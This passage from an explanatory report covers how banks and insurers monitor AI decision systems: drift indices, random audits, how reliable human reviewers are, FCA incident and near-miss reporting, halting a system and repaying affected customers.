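Banks commonly measure drift with the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share at launch. For each band, an analyst subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The index is the total over all bands:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

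Suppose half of the bank's applicants scored below the 10% cut-off at launch, but only 40% do now.

| Predicted risk | Share at launch | Share now | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10% | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) | 0.022 |
| 10% or more | 50% | 60% | 0.10 × ln(1.2) | 0.018 |

The index is about 0.04. By custom, analysts start to investigate at 0.1 and treat anything above 0.25 as a major change, so this result would not prompt an investigation. Yet a tenth of the population has moved across the cut-off, which at this bank means 10,000 more refusals a year. The split would have to reach about 34% and 66% before the index passed 0.1. With borrowers and non-borrowers as the two bands, the fall in Upstart's conversion from 23.9% to 20.6% gives an index of only 0.006.

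The customary limits also ignore sample size. With 2,000 applications a week, chance usually moves the share of applications scoring below the cut-off by about one percentage point, so a ten-point shift is certainly real. With 100 applications a week and ten score bands, the index would average about 0.09 even if nothing had changed, and it would pass 0.1 about one week in three. A bank would do better to set its own limits based on how many extra wrongful decisions it will tolerate.

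Some failures leave the index at zero. If applicants' scores stay the same but those with a predicted risk of 8% now default 14% of the time, the index won't move, because it doesn't use outcomes. It also barely moves when a change affects a small group. If an update pushes every applicant paid in cash above the cut-off, and they make up 2% of the total, the bank refuses all of them but the index is only 0.0016. Calculating it separately for each input and each large enough group helps, though an analyst still has to find out whether a change came from a software fault or from an advertising campaign.

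Noticing a failure helps only if somebody acts on it. When a model drifts, an insurer might change a threshold, limit the model's use or add human review, according to Coverager's account of the August meeting. The National Law Review reports that the FCA found no clear route for escalating problems at some British firms, so staff who saw one would have struggled to get it acted on.

### How a random audit finds errors that nobody appeals

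In the earlier example of an insurer with 100,000 denials, the few appeals revealed almost nothing about the true error rate. The insurer could learn far more by choosing 400 denials at random and having experts decide each case again. If 20 of the 400 turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, and its margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.02

The true rate is therefore probably between 3% and 7%, which means 3,000 to 7,000 wrong denials. At half an hour per file, the audit takes 200 hours. The margin of error would be almost the same for a million denials, because it depends mainly on sample size. Halving the margin would take 1,600 files.

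The experts should not see the original decision, since they may be inclined to agree with it. Their own mistakes can also distort the error rate they report. If 2% of the denials are wrong, and the experts also misjudge 3% of the correct ones, they will report an error rate of about 5%, and most of the errors they report will be their own. A second expert should therefore review every case the first one marks as wrong, and some of the others.

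A sample of 400 can also be too small to reveal a problem in one group. If 5% of the denials concern patients with dementia, the sample will include about 20 such denials. If two of those 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The insurer can sample extra files from such a group if it gives them less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

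Audits work best when the file contains the right answer. For example, an expert can check whether the bank's document reader extracted the correct salary or whether an insurance policy covers a treatment. But nobody can tell from a file whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a lender also needs the experiment described earlier, in which it approves a random sample of people it would normally refuse.

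### When does human review work?

Many firms rely on a person to check an AI system's output. According to Legal 500, version 7.0 of the NAIC supplement, the draft guide for American insurance examiners, has three questions about such reviews.

The examiner considers whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether overrides happen and are recorded. A job description isn't enough to show this. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that staff could be disciplined for departing from the forecast. If so, staff had little authority in practice.

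The reviewer also needs the experience and qualifications to evaluate the tool. A clerk without medical training may spot a wrong date of birth but can't judge whether a patient with a broken hip is ready to go home.

The examiner checks whether the process is designed to support effective oversight, and whether the insurer can show that this oversight works, using measures such as override and escalation rates. Coverager adds that reviewers need enough time and information to question the output. Plaintiffs allege that doctors at Cigna spent one second on each claim, which would leave them no time to use their authority or qualifications.

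Experiments suggest that even capable reviewers often go along with a wrong answer. In a study published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

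In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen of Harvard University asked people recruited online to estimate the risk that borrowers would default. Participants who saw an algorithm's estimates couldn't reliably judge how accurate the algorithm was, and they didn't adjust how much they relied on it to match its performance.

People are also bad at finding rare mistakes. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same is true of loan files, improving a model will make its errors rarer and its reviewers less likely to catch those that remain.

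None of these studies observed bank or insurance staff at their usual work. Loan officers may learn from seeing which of their own loans go bad, but they have long queues and managers who want decisions quickly. Staff in these jobs very likely show the same tendency to agree, though probably not at the exact percentages the studies found.

### What a low override rate means

A low override rate can come from a good model or a reviewer who isn't paying attention. Suppose two insurers each have a person review 1,000 outputs, and neither reviewer changes a correct one.

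| | Good model, attentive reviewer | Poor model, inattentive reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Share of these the reviewer catches | 90% | 18% |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 2 | 82 |

An examiner who saw only the override rates couldn't tell these insurers apart. A random audit of 400 outputs the reviewers had accepted would find about one error at the first insurer and 33 at the second.

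An insurer can also plant known mistakes in its reviewer's queue. If each insurer planted 50, the attentive reviewer would catch about 45 and the inattentive one about 9. The insurer has to remove the planted cases before they reach a customer. It should also tell staff that it runs such tests, because they could lose trust in it if the tests were secret.

A high override rate is also ambiguous. The model may be poor, or reviewers may distrust it and replace its good decisions with worse ones. The insurer can check by having an expert decide some of the overridden cases again without knowing which answer came from the model.

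Reviewers may also do better if they record their own decision before they see the system's. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Deciding first also takes longer, so a firm might require it for only a random tenth of cases.

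The FCA has warned firms not to rely too heavily on human intervention. If staff keep having to correct an AI model, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). This is sensible advice, because a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes still misses one in ten, so more mistakes get through when the model makes more of them.

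### Reporting incidents and near-misses

A firm's monitoring detects only its own failures. If a supplier's update breaks the income-reading software at twelve banks, each bank may spend weeks finding the fault alone unless someone collects reports from all of them.

In March 2026, British regulators published rules on incident reporting that take effect on 18 March 2027. Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* defines an incident as a disruption that interrupts a service to an outside user or compromises the availability, integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of that user's data. Larger firms must send a first report within 24 hours of deciding that an incident is reportable, or within four hours if they provide payment services. A final report is due within 30 working days of fixing the problem, although firms can take up to 60 if necessary.

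This definition suits a crashed payment system much better than a faulty model that keeps running. A lender that wrongly refuses 5,000 people hasn't interrupted its service, since every applicant got a prompt answer. A misread salary might count as damage to the integrity of a customer's data, but a badly calibrated risk estimate probably wouldn't. The deadline also starts only when the firm decides the incident is reportable, so a firm whose staff don't know whom to tell may report very late and still meet the deadline.

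The FCA's March rules on major incidents do not require firms to report near-misses. But on 19 October 2026, the FCA said that these rules will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Legal 500. The Paypers reports the FCA as saying that firms' incident reporting "must" extend to these cases. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called near-miss reporting for AI agents "a regulatory priority". The FCA will probably have to amend the rules or issue guidance before firms have a clear duty to report near-misses. It will also need to define "significant", because a large bank's ordinary controls block many payments every day, which could otherwise count as near-misses.

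Regulators have good reason to collect reports of near-misses as well as losses. Suppose a bank's agents attempt 100 mistaken payments in a year, and a spending cap stops 95 of them. A regulator that hears only about losses will learn of five. Reports of the other 95 could show that the agents keep confusing two suppliers with similar names, and might next make a mistake small enough to fit under the cap.

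Reports from financial firms may miss failures, because a failure can start at a technology company. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as for financial firms. Providers and platforms that the FCA doesn't regulate have no obvious duty to report to it.

### Why firms under-report

Firms don't know about many of their failures, because a wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal in the records and a near-miss harms no one who would complain.

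A firm that knows about a failure has reasons not to report it. A report may lead to an investigation or a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to competitors who can avoid the same mistake. The firm also decides for itself whether an event was serious enough to report, and a manager whose bonus depends on the system can usually find a reason why it wasn't. An employee who accidentally caused the problem may fear for their job. An article on Mondaq argues that firms need a suitable culture as well as formal controls to stay in charge of increasingly autonomous systems. That culture depends largely on whether staff feel safe admitting mistakes.

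Confidential reporting, which aviation already uses, is one way to learn of failures. Since 1976, NASA has run a scheme in which pilots and others report safety problems in confidence. NASA removes their names, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach of the rules can generally avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for financial AI could encourage reports of near-misses, but it would be harder to justify for failures that have already cost customers money, because those customers need to know who owes them compensation.

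Regulators also have to be careful when comparing how many near-misses banks report. If one bank reports 40 and another reports two, the first may have worse systems or may be looking harder for problems. Penalising it for the higher figure would discourage other banks from looking.

### What public incident databases can show

Public databases of AI incidents avoid the problem of confidential reports, but they depend on what journalists write. Popchanovska and colleagues built their collection of articles from three such sources, including a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The sources define "harm", "risk" and "incident" differently, so an event might qualify for one database but not another.

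A bank listing possible failures before a launch can search these databases for cases its own staff would not have thought of. The databases also contain some evidence on how organisations respond. The researchers found explicit mitigation measures in about 71% of the articles, and had to add a category called "Avoidance & Denial" to an existing classification. In the remaining articles, the organisation may have done nothing, or the journalist may not have mentioned what it did.

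Incident databases can't show how often AI systems fail. An incident rate needs the number of decisions as well as the number of failures, and the databases contain only failures that reached the news. A credit limit that angers a well-known entrepreneur is much more likely to be reported than 5,000 unnoticed wrongful refusals. The databases also cover potential harm, so an accusation can count as an incident even if an investigation later finds no wrongdoing, as New York's regulator did with the Apple Card. If the number of articles about AI in banking doubles in a year, banks may be making more mistakes, using more AI or getting more press attention.

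### Stopping a system and falling back

A firm that finds a serious fault has to decide whether to stop the system. The FCA's examples of good practice include clearly defined triggers for escalation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It helps to let anyone on duty stop the system and to require a senior person's approval to restart it, because an unnecessary pause is usually cheaper than a fault that runs all weekend.

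A partial stop may be enough. If the bank knows that the income reader fails only on statements with transfers from savings, it can send those statements to staff and keep using the reader for the rest. If it doesn't know the cause, it is safer to stop using the reader altogether.

The bank then needs another way to make decisions. At 20 minutes each, 2,000 applications a week would take about 19 full-time loan officers. If the bank now employs five, they could handle about a quarter of the applications, and some may not have assessed a loan without the model for years. An old scorecard that uses income that applicants enter themselves would be less accurate, but it could process all the applications if the bank has kept it working.

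Stopping an agent can leave a task half finished. Suppose an agent has moved £3,000 out of a customer's savings to pay a tax bill, and the bank switches it off before it makes the payment. The customer may lose interest on the savings and incur a penalty for paying late. Coverager says the aim is to be able to reconstruct what the agent did, stop it and return the process to a safe state. In this example, bank staff would need a log of completed steps to know that they should either pay the bill or put the money back.

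### Repaying customers

A firm has to find the people affected before it can repay them. If the bank has kept each application along with the reader's output and the version that produced it, it can run the corrected reader on every application since the update. Suppose the fault understated incomes for three weeks and affected 6,000 applications, and the corrected reader changes 180 refusals to approvals. The bank can write to those 180 people to offer them a loan. The offer won't fully help a woman who has already borrowed £2,000 elsewhere and will pay £150 more in interest. Fair compensation would cover the £150 and perhaps include something for her trouble.

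If the fault overstated incomes instead, some borrowers will have loans they can't afford. Cancelling the loan and demanding the money back would make things worse, so the bank might waive the interest and agree lower payments.

In Britain, a customer who disagrees with a firm's response to a complaint can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes free for consumers. The FCA has confirmed that customers can use this route when a firm's use of AI breaks FCA rules and harms them, according to Mondaq. Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* notes that the FCA's complaints rules are also relevant to AI. Under guidance in those rules, firms that find a recurring problem should consider compensating customers who have not complained. This matters for automated decisions because most of the 180 people whose salary a computer misread will never suspect the error.

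People who act on advice from a general-purpose chatbot are in a weaker position. The Paypers reports that only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse if such advice goes wrong. British regulators have asked businesses to consider how users of personal agents will get redress, but have left the details to the businesses.

Firms can't repay some people even when they want to. A motorist who saw an inflated quote, closed the page and bought a policy elsewhere may have left no name or address, and the insurer can't know how much the mistake cost them.
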